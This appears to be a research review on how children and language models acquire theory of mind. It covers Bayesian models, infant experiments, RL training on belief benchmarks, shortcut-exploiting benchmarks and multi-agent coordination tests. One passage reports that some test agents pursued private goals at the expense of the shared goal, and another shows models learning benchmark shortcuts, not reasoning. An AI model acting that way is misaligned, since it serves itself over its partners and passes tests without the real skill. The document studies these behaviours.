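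Looking inside a model is a more direct way to find out how it gets its answers. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 study of two models with about seven billion parameters each. The researchers could use the models' internal activity to determine separately what a character believed and what was true. Changing this activity changed the models' answers, including on kinds of theory-of-mind questions the researchers had not used to find it. So some models keep a character's belief apart from the facts. In later work, however, the internal records of belief shifted with small changes in wording, while the records of the facts stayed fairly stable.

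Nobody can yet run the comparison on the strongest models, because only a few open model families have public checkpoints. But with open models, researchers could control everything the learner reads, which they can't do with children. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose pretraining models on text without stories in the Sally-Anne format. Researchers could also remove sentences with "thinks that" from one model's training text and conversations from another's. This would repeat the 2003 training studies on learners whose only information about people comes from text.

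## Learning by revising a theory, by using oneself as a model, and by direct training

A child who hears people talk about what others think still has to work out what thinking is and how it affects what people do. *Learning about the mind from evidence* (Meltzoff and Gopnik, 2013) compares three accounts of how she does this. According to innate-module accounts such as Alan Leslie's, she starts with the essentials, and experience changes them only a little. According to simulation accounts, she uses her own mind as a model and projects her own experiences onto others. Meltzoff and Gopnik favour the "theory-theory", the view that a child's understanding of the mind is a theory about hidden causes, which she revises when people do things it didn't predict.

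A developer who accepted the innate-module account would build theory of mind into the agent. The other two accounts describe ways of learning that a machine could copy. A developer can also train a model directly on questions about beliefs, as psychologists have done with children.

### Two theories about Sally

Goodman, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Intuitive Theories of Mind*, expressed the theory-theory as a choice between two causal networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. In both, Sally's action depends on her belief and her desire. In the simpler network, her belief always matches the toy's real location. In the richer one, it also depends on what she saw. If she didn't see the toy being moved, she usually still believes it is in the basket, but with probability γ she has found out some other way, for example because her sister told her.

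Both networks include a small probability ε that Sally wants something other than the toy, in which case she is equally likely to go to either place. On average, Goodman and colleagues' starting assumptions put ε at 0.09 and γ at 0.17. These are the resulting predictions when Sally misses the move:

| | Simpler theory | Richer theory |
|---|---|---|
| She looks in the basket, where she left the toy | 0.045 | 0.803 |
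| She looks in the box, where it is now | 0.955 | 0.197 |

Either theory can turn out wrong, but a wrong prediction is stronger evidence against the simpler one. Sally going to the basket is about 18 times as probable under the richer theory, because the simpler theory can explain it only by supposing that she didn't want her toy. Sally going to the box is only five times as probable under the simpler theory, because the richer theory includes the possibility that somebody told her where the toy was.

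Goodman and colleagues suggest why children might hold the simpler theory at first. The richer theory has an extra unknown, γ. A theory that could fit many patterns gives each of them less probability, so Bayes' rule favours the simpler one until there is enough evidence for the richer one. Everyday evidence is also misleading, since parents often seem to know about things they haven't seen. Goodman and colleagues gave their model simulated events in batches of 27. In 20 of these, someone saw an object move and went to the right place. In six more, someone missed the move but went to the right place anyway. Only one showed a person searching in the old place. The model favoured the simpler theory at first, then switched to the richer one as these rare events added up.

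An example with invented numbers shows how such a switch works. Suppose a child starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the simpler theory, and each surprising search is nine times as probable under the richer one. After one such search the odds are even, and after two they are 9 to 1 for the richer theory. A real child would need more than two, because the odds move back a little every time an uninformed person happens to search in the right place.

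When the odds are nearly even, a single event should be enough to change a child's prediction. Goodman and colleagues tested this with 49 three- and four-year-olds at a science museum. One picture book told the Sally-Anne story with a teddy bear, which is moved out of a basket while Sally is away. The children predicted where Sally would look, saw her go to the basket, and explained why. In a "psychic" book, Billy doesn't see his cookie being moved but goes straight to its new location.

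Of the 45 children who remembered where the objects were, 15 predicted the new place in both books and 20 predicted the old place in both. The other ten first expected Sally to look in the new place, the box. After seeing her go to the old place, the basket, they expected Billy to look in the old place too. No child who had predicted the old place switched to the new one after seeing Billy's psychic search.

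The children's explanations also differed as the model predicted. Children who always chose the new place talked more about desires, and one said of Sally, "well, that's where she wants to look". Children who always chose the old place talked more about what people saw or believed, and one suggested that Billy had heard his sister moving the cookie.

The one-way switching fits the model, but Leslie could explain it too. A child who already understands beliefs, but can barely stop herself from naming the toy's real location, might need to see the right answer only once. The model also starts with both theories and only chooses between them. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain how a child finds the richer theory among many possible ones. Meltzoff and Gopnik point to hierarchical Bayesian models, which learn general principles, such as that beliefs and desires cause actions,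 at the same time as particular hypotheses. Simulations show that this can work in principle.

Agent A could use the same method to choose between two theories about agent B: that B always knows the current state of the project, or that B knows only what it has read. If B rereads most files before using them, the first, simpler theory will predict its behavior correctly for weeks. A should then give a lot of weight to the one time B opens the wrong folder, instead of dismissing it as a slip. Finding the second theory should be easier for A than for a child, since a language model has been trained on many stories that depend on it.

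### Blindfolds

Twelve-month-olds turn to see what an adult is facing, even if she is wearing a blindfold, but not if her eyes are closed. Meltzoff and Brooks (2008) suspected in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others* that this was because infants have often shut their own eyes but have little experience of blindfolds. This is the "like me" account, in which infants use their own experience to interpret people in the same position.

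To test it, an experimenter repeatedly held a black cloth between an infant and a toy, for a total of about seven minutes. For some infants the cloth was opaque, and for others it had a window cut in it. A baseline group only played with the cloth on a table. The experimenter then covered her eyes with an opaque cloth and turned towards one of two objects, and did this four times. Infants gained a point each time they looked first at that object and lost a point each time they looked first at the other, so scores could range from −4 to 4.

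Meltzoff and Brooks also tested 18-month-olds, who normally know that a blindfold blocks the view. One group of these infants had a cloth with a fine black mesh instead of a window. The mesh looked opaque but was transparent from close up. The table gives the average scores of the 96 younger and 72 older infants.

| Infants' own experience | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Cloth blocked their view | 0.12 | 0.12 |
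| They could see through the cloth | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| Cloth lay on the table | 0.56 | 0.33 |

These effects are small, about half a look in four trials for the younger infants and just under one for the older ones. The older infants' result is more informative, because the training can't simply have sped up something they were about to learn anyway. It taught them something false about ordinary blindfolds, and they applied it to the adult. They can't have done this by matching appearances either, since an infant behind a cloth sees the toy or blackness, not her own covered face.

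Infants may have attributed an experience of seeing to the adult, or they may only have learned that this cloth is see-through. Meltzoff and Brooks favor a third possibility, that infants learn a general rule about a viewer, a barrier and an object, which applies equally to themselves and others. If so, simulation and theory-theory are more similar than they seem. Meltzoff and Gopnik therefore treat "others are like me" as a strong starting assumption that a child can revise as she learns how people differ. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* reproduces the blindfold results in a probabilistic model for robots by adding a yes-or-no variable for the blindfold.

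*Great apes use self experience to anticipate* (Kano et al., 2019) describes how Atsushi Senju and colleagues extended the method to false beliefs in 2011. Eighteen-month-olds first tried either an opaque blindfold or a trick one they could see through. They then watched a film in which a puppet put a toy in the left of two boxes, an actor put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. When the actor uncovered her eyes, 14 of the 18 infants who had tried the opaque blindfold looked first at the window above the left box, as if they expected her to reach there. Only 6 of the 18 who had tried the trick blindfold did so.

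This is a clever design, because every infant saw the same film and only their own experience could make their expectations differ. But it uses the eye-tracking method from Southgate's 2007 experiment, which Kampis and colleagues found unreliable. With 18 infants in each group, the difference needs a large replication before it can support much. The gaze-following result doesn't have this problem, but it concerns only whether someone can see, not what she believes.

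### A network that learns from its own beliefs

To learn to report beliefs, ToMnet needed a record of what other agents believed. An artificial agent can instead record its own beliefs, and Bianco and Ognibene (2022) used such a record as training data in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*.

Their agent looks for a target on an 11 by 11 grid but can see only the 5 by 5 area around it. As it searches, it keeps a probability that the target is in each square, and these probabilities are its beliefs. A separate network receives the map and up to five of the agent's past steps, and learns to predict the agent's target, next action and next position. One version also learns to predict the agent's beliefs. After training, the network observes other agents without access to their beliefs.

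Each training map provided 30 searches, so the training sets ranged from 150 searches on five maps to 9,000 on 300. The network then had to pick out the target on ten new maps, which also contained three identical-looking distractors.

| Searches tested | Training maps | Learns beliefs too | Doesn't learn beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 59.3% | 61.5% |
| All | 25 | 69.5% | 67.6% |
| All | 300 | 72.4% | 71.6% |
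| Target still hidden from the agent, distractors in view | 15 | 58.2% | 51.1% |
| Target still hidden from the agent, distractors in view | 300 | 61.6% | 63.1% |

Although both versions get the same input, the one that also learns to predict beliefs is better at predicting targets. Bianco and Ognibene think this is because the extra task discourages the network from memorising its examples. This would explain why the extra task helps most with a moderate amount of data, since the network overfits both tasks when it has very little data and can do without the extra task when it has a lot. Learning to predict beliefs also helps more when the agent is still searching, because its path then depends on where it thinks the target might be.

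The network also worked on agents unlike the one it had learned from. Some of these planned with a tenth as much computation and took up to four times as long to find the target. After training on 25 maps, the network that learned beliefs still identified 65.8% of their targets. But its advantage over the other version shrank from 1.9 points to 0.8, and after training on 120 maps the advantage disappeared. A follow-up, *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (Bianco, Rigato and colleagues, 2024), also varied the agents' speed. Accuracy fell when the agents were slower than the one the network had learned from, but not when they were faster.

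The follow-up goes too far in presenting these results as support for the view that infants attribute beliefs. The researchers gave the network beliefs as ready-made labels, and the fact that the network benefits from such labels doesn't show whether infants have them. The agents are often uncertain, but nobody has misled them, because the grids contain no one like Anne, who moves the target while the agent isn't looking.

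This approach appeals to builders because an agent's logs already contain the data. Agent A could search its logs for every time it opened a file in the wrong place, note what it had and hadn't read by then, and learn how out-of-date information leads to mistakes. Having A report from memory what it had known would be unwise, because Ackerman's language models judged other players' knowledge far better than their own. For them, the self is a poor model of others unless something other than the language model keeps the record.

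### Training children

Psychologists have also tried teaching theory of mind directly. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Stefan Hofmann and colleagues combined 45 controlled experiments covering 1,529 children. Trained children scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher than children in control groups, so the average trained child outscored roughly 77% of the untrained ones. This is a large effect for an educational programme, but children who practised false-belief stories may have improved only at those stories.

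Some studies have therefore tested children on something they had not practised. Meltzoff and Gopnik describe two, by Virginia Slaughter and Alison Gopnik in 1996 and by Jennifer Amsterlaw and Henry Wellman in 2006. In both, three-and-a-half-year-olds who received evidence about people's beliefs came to understand false beliefs sooner than children who didn't. They also improved on related ideas, such as the difference between what an object looks like and what it is, and how people come to know things. The benefit was clearest when the children had to explain the evidence, not just describe it. Training can also affect behaviour well beyond the test, as in another experiment where it led honest children to start lying.

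### Training language models

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) looked for similar transfer in a language model with seven billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which had worked well for mathematics and logic puzzles. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program gives it one point if the answer is right, plus a tenth of a point for using the required format.

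The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each combination of three sets of questions. Hi-ToM has Sally-Anne stories about the nested beliefs of up to four characters, FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has stories written to be difficult. Each set provided 900 training examples. The models improved greatly on the sets they were trained on. Training on FANToM, for instance, raised accuracy on new FANToM questions from 27% to 91.5%.

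None of these gains carried over to OpenToM, a fourth set that the researchers had kept out of training. The untrained model scored 59.2% on it when it reasoned in writing, and the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. The model that scored 91.5% on FANToM also didn't improve on questions about the same conversations that asked for a list of everyone who knew a fact.

The results on Hi-ToM were stranger. The researchers trained one model on questions with one, two or three nested minds and also tested it on questions with four.

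| Nested minds | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 (not in training) | 34.2% | 94.2% |

Someone who followed the nesting would find each extra mind harder to track. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model had found a pattern in how a program had generated the stories.

### The shortcut

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a shortcut for answering Hi-ToM questions. Suppose a question asks where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. Answering it properly requires working out what each of them saw and what each knows about the others. The shortcut is to ignore Emma and Jack and name the place where the beans are when Nathan leaves. This gives the correct answer to 95% of all Hi-ToM questions, and 99% of those with three or four nested minds.

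Zhong and colleagues then checked eight popular sets of questions for such rules. They showed a language model a small sample, asked it to suggest shortcuts, turned each suggestion into a program, and ran it on other questions from the set. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked separately for superficial clues, such as the right answer being longer. Four of the eight sets failed, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. Questions that ask where someone thinks an object is were especially vulnerable to shortcuts, because a program can generate such questions by tracking objects and exits. Questions about intentions were less vulnerable.

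Zhong and colleagues used the four clean sets to train a model of the same size and family. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the right answers, and reinforcement learning, both with and without written reasoning. The table shows the results of training on OpenToM. For the middle column, the researchers made small changes to stories, such as replacing "like" with "dislike", so that the right answer changed. This training did not include ToMATO, which consists of conversations.

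| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | Altered OpenToM stories | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.0% | 67.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | 66.0% | 56.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 70.4% |

Without written reasoning, reinforcement learning reached only 78.7% on OpenToM. With it, training on first-order questions alone also taught the model something about nested beliefs. The model answered 74.3% of second-order questions correctly, compared with 65.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 45.7% without training. About half of its genuine mistakes came from losing track of whose belief or which object the question was about. It sometimes gave a first-order answer to a second-order question, which was the most common mistake among the five-year-olds Arslan and colleagues studied.

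So small models can learn more than shortcuts when the training data contain none. Training on OpenToM added 2.9 points on ToMATO, about an eighth of the 22.5 points added by training on ToMATO itself, even though neither set contains shortcuts. Accuracy on ExploreToM rose by nine points, but that set contains shortcuts, so the gain is hard to interpret. The results therefore support a weaker version of Sarangi and Salam's conclusion, in which these models learn to reason about a particular kind of story but apply little of what they learn to other kinds. Much larger models may do better, but neither study tested any.

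### Exploring and carrying over

Gopnik has argued that language models mostly pass on what people have already found out, whereas children find things out by exploring. The infants in Meltzoff and Brooks's study explored a good deal. Many of those with the opaque cloth lifted it in front of their own eyes and lowered it again, and those with the trick cloth leaned back and forth to see when it became transparent.

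Experiments on reaching give her some support. Gerson and Woodward (2013), in *Learning from their own actions*, found that three-month-olds learned more about an action by doing it than by watching it, but the benefit of this brief training didn't generalise broadly. Meltzoff and Brooks also cite an experiment by Szilvia Biro and Alan Leslie in which infants who watched a sticky rod pick up toys learned much the same as other infants had from wearing sticky mittens. Exploration evidently helps, but the Nicaraguan homesigners' trouble with false beliefs suggests that it isn't enough by itself.

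Her argument is stronger about shortcuts. A model in reinforcement learning explores only by trying several answers to each question and learning which earn a reward. It can't change the story. If the shortcut gives the right answer in almost every story, the rewards do little to discourage it, however long the model trains. A child who suspected that only Nathan's exit mattered could send Emma out of the room first and see what happened.

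On present evidence, revising a theory carries over best to new problems. The children in the two studies that Meltzoff and Gopnik describe improved on ideas they had not practised, probably because they had learned how seeing leads to believing and not just where Sally looks. Using oneself as a model carries over immediately and needs no data about the other person, but it works only as far as that person is like oneself. It works for a blindfold, which blocks everyone's view in the same way, and less well for an agent that plans differently. Direct training of language models carries over least, at least when it consists of answering fixed questions.

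A builder could combine the three methods in a simulated software project. Agent A would start by assuming that another agent, B, reasons as A does. A could then move files, sometimes while B is watching and sometimes while B is away, and choose whether to send B a message. It would predict which folder B will open and revise its assumptions when the prediction is wrong. To measure what A had learned, the builder would need to test A on a different kind of task with different partners, and check that no simple rule scores as well.

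## Answering questions about beliefs versus acting on them

Agent A may correctly answer a question about where agent B thinks the settings file is, and still not send B a message that would help it find the file. Most research on theory of mind in language models has tested only answers, because psychologists had already written the test stories and short replies are easy to score. Some newer tests also require the model to act. The two results often differ, and sometimes a model does better at acting than at answering.

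### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tasks. In one kind of task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and the model has to say what she thinks is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how Kosinski tried to keep the models from relying on memory. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do.

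Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, summarise the dilemma Kosinski drew from language models passing theory-of-mind tests. Either the tests are valid and the models have a theory of mind, or the models don't have one and psychologists must rethink their tests. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, rejected both options. He thought the tests could be valid for people and still give little information about a machine that passes them.

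In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman made small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original, still answered that she would believe the label.

That year, Max van Duijn, Bram van Dijk and colleagues compared 11 models with 73 children aged seven to ten. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025) reprints the study. The researchers gave the models original test stories, versions with new names and objects, and entirely new stories that tested the same idea. GPT-4 scored close to perfect on the Strange Stories, and rewriting them made almost no difference to the larger models' scores. But on second-order beliefs, even GPT-4 fell well below the children's average when the story was entirely new.

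The children averaged only 0.23 on second-order beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because they had to type and explain their answers. GPT-4 therefore did very badly. However, the children apparently saw only the original version, so nobody knows how much a new story would have lowered their scores.

None of the four models with only pretraining matched the children overall, but several of the larger models with post-training did. The researchers suggest that post-training rewards a model for taking its listener into account, much as people reward a child for cooperative conversation. Post-training may also just teach the model to answer questions, although the researchers tried to allow for this by giving the pretrained models sentences to complete.

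In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. They also gave people altered stories like Ullman's, and people did worse on these too, though still much better than the models. Keller and Eisenmann cite later work that traced many of the models' errors to gaps in their knowledge of the physical world. Many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out what Sam could see through the transparent bag, so Ullman's alterations had partly tested whether models understand transparency.

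### The same answer by another method

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers who reported successes and those who reported failures were testing different things. Let *M* be the mental state that people infer from a story and *f* the procedure they use to infer it, and let *M*′ and *f*′ be the model's equivalents. Researchers who reported successes had mostly tested whether *M* = *M*′, while those who reported failures usually wanted to know whether *f* = *f*′. For example, a system that looks up memorised products will agree with one that multiplies for every pair of numbers in its table, and only a pair outside the table can reveal the difference.

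A model can answer a question about someone's beliefs correctly without reasoning about those beliefs. Suppose Anne's fork moves from the kitchen to the bedroom while she is out. A model may predict that she will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. A company can also train its model on the failures that researchers publish, so that it passes those items without reasoning any differently. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". They recommend testing models whose weights anyone can download, because a company can't quietly change those models.

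Wrong answers can mislead too, because stories that block shortcuts tend to be more complicated, and a model may fail because it lost track of a detail rather than because it can't reason about beliefs. Putting a scene into words can also add hints. A child watching a puppet show about Sam doesn't need to be told that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. A reader who is told this may assume the writer had a reason for including it, and conclude that Sam can rely only on the label.

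Hu and colleagues want tests to focus on the procedure. They point to AGENT, where a program can train on agents that cross a bridge over a pit and then be tested on agents that go through a hole in a wall. The scenes look different, but in both the agent is saving effort.

This is good advice, although *f* = *f*′ is a stricter standard than a builder needs. Psychologists still disagree about what *f* is, and A could serve B just as well with another reliable procedure. The builder does need to know whether A's procedure will keep working in untested situations.

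### Expecting rock and not playing paper

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that most tests don't measure what the model does with its answer. They use "literal theory of mind" for the ability to correctly answer questions about what others believe, want or will do, and "functional theory of mind" for the ability to also choose one's own actions well based on those answers. Testers can usually assume that people who have the first ability have the second, since someone who expects her opponent to play rock will play paper. Language models don't reliably act on their predictions in this way, a problem that van Duijn and colleagues call the knowing-doing gap.

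Riemer and colleagues measure each ability separately:

literal error = distance between predicted and actual actions

functional regret = Σₜ (rₜ* − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the agent's reward in round *t*, and rₜ* is what the best strategy against this partner would have earned in that round. In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. The model gains 1 point for a win and loses 1 for a loss. A perfect player would win every round and a random player would average 0 points, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round.

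The researchers also asked each model to predict the partner's moves and calculated what its regret would have been if it had acted on those predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round, acting on predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
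| LLaMA-2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion version | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

The LLaMA-2 models predicted that their opponent would play rock, but chose their own moves almost at random. Random play is the safest strategy against an opponent who exploits any pattern, but it makes no sense against one who has played rock ninety times in a row.

Better predictions would not have solved the problem. When the researchers told a newer model, LLaMA-3 70B, the partner's actual next move, it still had a regret of 0.24 per round. This fell to 0.15 when the prompt stressed getting the highest reward. The counting program did better than the model did with either prompt, although it had to infer the partner's habit.

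DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason in writing, showed the opposite gap. It nearly always made the winning move but was much worse at predicting what its partner would do. The predictions and moves came from separate prompts, so it may have reasoned well about one and badly about the other. It was also less consistent with partners that reacted to its moves. In rock, paper, scissors its regret rose to 0.91, but in a coordination game it did better than the counting program.

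These experiments are good evidence that an agent can have a high literal score and a low functional score, or the reverse. They are weaker evidence about theory of mind, because the counting program does very well on both measures without representing its partner's beliefs or desires. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define theory of mind by what the agent achieves and not by how it does so. But a partner that always plays rock has no false beliefs, so a test of whether A can act on B's mistake about the settings file has to include a B that is mistaken.

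### Stronger models, harder partners

The models in Riemer and colleagues' experiments are now old, and some newer ones play much better. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models against programs that adapt to their opponents. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. A program played the employer and took account of what the employee expected it to do. GPT-5, playing the employee, earned about as much as the 67 human participants. In a version of rock, paper, scissors, it adjusted to opponents that reasoned at different depths and did better than people.

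The researchers also had three older models predict the employer's choice before making their own. All three earned much more.

| Model | Average payoff without predicting | Average payoff with predicting | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | about chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | above chance |

Accurate predictions can't explain the improvement in the first two models. Across all the groups, including people, players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the extra step may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive. Being less repetitive would help against this employer even if the models understood nothing about it.

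In competitive games like these, a player can do well by being hard to predict. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a cooperative game instead, in which two players must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. For a surgeon and a chef, the words might be "scalpel", which fits the surgeon, "oven", which fits the chef, "knife", which fits both, and "time", a common word that fits neither. The best choice depends on who knows what, and the instructions tell both players this.

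| What the players know | Best word |
|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | knife |
| The surgeon knows that the other is a chef, but the chef knows nothing about the surgeon | oven |
| Neither knows the other's profession | time |

In the second case, the surgeon has to rule out both "scalpel" and "knife", because the chef has no reason to choose either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly always right in the first two cases, but did poorly in the third unless it was prompted to consider what its partner knew. Most of the other 13 models agreed on the best word in only 20–30% of games in the second case, usually because the better-informed player did not account for how little its partner knew. Two players choosing at random would both pick the best word about 6% of the time.

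Nearly all of those 13 were small models, with 1 to 31 billion parameters, so the study can't show how the best models compare with one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage, because it wrote the word lists. Still, it had trouble in the third case. A surgeon who chooses "scalpel" there assumes her partner knows her profession, which is the same kind of mistake as expecting Sally to know about the box.

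### Household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of theory of mind on the same tasks. Its 300 tasks take place in a simulated 3D home, and nearly all are for two or three agents. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms and send only a few messages, and often can't message every partner. Each also has private information, such as which cabinet an object belongs in. This information never includes advice on how to coordinate, so the agents must work out whom to tell, what to say and when.

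The researchers write each goal partly in terms of knowledge. If φ stands for "the fridge is open", then K_B(φ) means that agent B knows it is open, and K_C(K_B(φ)) means that C knows that B knows. The tasks use up to three nested levels of knowledge. An agent knows something if it has seen it or received a message about it.

A coding agent writes the tasks, and several programs check them. In the most important check, the agents attempt the task with all private information shared among them. If they still fail, the researchers discard the task because it is too hard for reasons unrelated to who knows what. Without this check, 51% of the tasks would have been unsolvable even with full information. In the real test, the agents get twice as many turns and messages as in the check.

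The functional score is the share of tasks in which the agents bring about the required physical state of the home. The literal score comes from questions at the end of each run about what another agent knows or thinks, such as whether it thinks the fridge is open. These are the average results for a single run:

| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: answering | Hard: acting | Hard: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
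| Gemini Pro | 39% | 28% | 7% | 63% |
| Gemini Flash | 43% | 28% | 4% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 18% | 3% | 44% |
| o3 | 13% | 34% | 5% | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 5% | 6% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11% | 22% | 3% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3% | 0% | 8% | 37% |
| Average | 19% | 19% | 5% | 45% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that on the hard tasks, no model solved any task in all three of its runs, although the models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first figure requires success in all three runs and the second is an average over single runs. The gap is still large when both are measured the same way. In a single run, the models solved 5% of the tasks and answered 45% of the belief questions correctly, and the corresponding figures for all three runs are 0% and 16%.

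On the standard tasks, the models acted and answered about equally well on average, and both Gemini models acted better than they answered. These results fit less well with the idea that models know what others believe but can't act on it. The gap on the hard tasks comes partly from much higher scores on the belief questions. Every model answered these questions better than the ones about the standard tasks, even though the hard tasks were harder to complete, so the questions were probably easier.

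The coding agent writes new tasks similar to the earlier ones it receives as examples. Tasks that current models had failed made up 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set. Low scores are therefore partly a result of the design, and they don't indicate how often an agent would fail at ordinary housework. But the difficulty isn't limited to the models that supplied the failures, which were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2. The Gemini models' scores fell just as sharply.

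The percentages also come from a sample of 40 tasks from each set rather than the full 150, so small differences between models mean little. Three of the models had incomplete runs, which the researchers counted as failures. All seven models date from before the summer of 2026, and stronger ones have been released since.

### How the agents fail

In 37 of the 40 failed runs the researchers read, the problem was managing who knew what. These examples are more useful to someone building an agent than the overall scores.

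In seven cases, an agent had a fact its partner needed but sent it too late. One agent revealed which cabinet to use only after its partners had put the object on the wrong one and used up their messages. In another eight, an agent did its own part but never made sure that the right partner knew. One agent opened the fridge without telling the agents whose next step depended on it being open.

In four runs, agents wasted scarce messages. One agent was the only one that knew which table to use. It wrote to a partner it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to a partner it could reach. Other agents repeatedly asked a partner to do something in a room the partner wasn't allowed to enter. When agents also had private goals, some pursued them at the expense of the shared goal or revealed them at the wrong time.

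Several of these mistakes don't involve false beliefs. An agent that knows its partner can't enter the kitchen, but asks it to go there anyway, has failed to use a fact when planning. The models also did badly at every level of nesting, so the complexity of beliefs about beliefs can't be the main problem. Juneja and colleagues conclude that their check with shared information isolates theory of mind. This goes a little too far, because sharing everything also removes the need to ration messages and send them in time, which an agent could do badly even if it understood its partners perfectly.

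The researchers found some support for this when they relaxed their rules about private information. Success rose from 27% to 44% because some tasks now included hints about how to coordinate, and the agents followed them. This suggests that agent A could be improved easily with a standing instruction to tell B whenever A moves a file that B has opened.

### Does better theory of mind make a better assistant?

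If literal and functional theory of mind can come apart, then raising a model's score on stories may not make it more useful to people. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested this with four methods that had improved scores on existing theory-of-mind tests:

- Foresee and Reflect, a prompt that makes the model consider what may happen next and what would help.
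- Perspective taking, a prompt that makes it consider the situation from the other person's point of view.
- Supervised fine-tuning on theory-of-mind stories.
- Reinforcement learning on such stories.

The researchers applied the methods to GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, but couldn't use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o. The models worked through nine kinds of task in conversation with simulated users. Seven had a definite goal: mathematics at three levels, physics, moral reasoning, coding and document editing. The other two were counselling and emotional support.

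None of the methods reliably helped with the goal-oriented tasks. On the five question-answering subjects, GPT-4o averaged 83.2% without the methods and between 82.6% and 83.4% with them. Llama averaged 71.4% without them and slightly less with each one. Its physics score fell by 6.6 points after supervised fine-tuning, the only statistically significant change across the five subjects.

The supportive conversations improved somewhat. Both prompts raised GPT-4o's average rating for counselling from 7.37 to 7.58. Llama also benefited from perspective taking, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning lowered its ratings for ethics. Reinforcement learning lowered them the most, reducing the ethics rating for emotional support from 5.92 to 5.52.

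Gong and colleagues then asked 100 people to talk with the models about a problem of their own choice, such as pressure at work or university. In each of three rounds, participants ranked anonymous replies from the different versions of one model, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best. Random ranking would give each of the four GPT-4o versions an average rank of 2.50. The unmodified version averaged 2.53 and the best one 2.43. Llama's results were similar, and neither difference was statistically significant. The goal-oriented tasks were not tested with people.

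Most of the tasks may have needed little theory of mind. A student who asks for help with an equation has usually said what she wants, and the model mainly needs to get the algebra right. The methods may also have taught the models little beyond answering story questions, as in the training experiments where models learned shortcuts. The study can't separate these explanations. Both models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the result is best taken as a warning against judging an assistant by its scores on stories, not as evidence that understanding users is useless.

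Even a real improvement might not please everyone. In one case from the study, a user mentions having taken photos at an art gallery. The unmodified model offers to answer any questions, while the enhanced versions guess what the user might want to ask. Some users would welcome the guesses and others would find them tiresome, and a model that really understood its user would predict the reaction correctly.

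### Designing a sound test

An agent may fail a task because it didn't notice what its partner knew, or because it noticed but didn't act on it. A single score can't distinguish these failures, but a tester can by giving agent A several versions of the same task. Suppose A has moved a settings file and must decide whether to message its partner, B.

| Version | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
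| A and B both know everything | A can't do the task itself |
| A receives a list of what B knows and believes | A doesn't use B's beliefs when choosing what to do |
| The tester asks A where B thinks the file is | A hasn't kept track of what B has seen |
| A has only its own observations, and nobody asks about B | if A passes the other three, it can do each step but doesn't think of B without a prompt |

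The check in the first version comes from EnactToM, and the list in the second comes from Ackerman's game. As in that game, A should have to give up something to send a message, and B should have seen the file move in half of the cases. The tester should also check that a crude program, such as one that only counts B's past choices, does worse than A.

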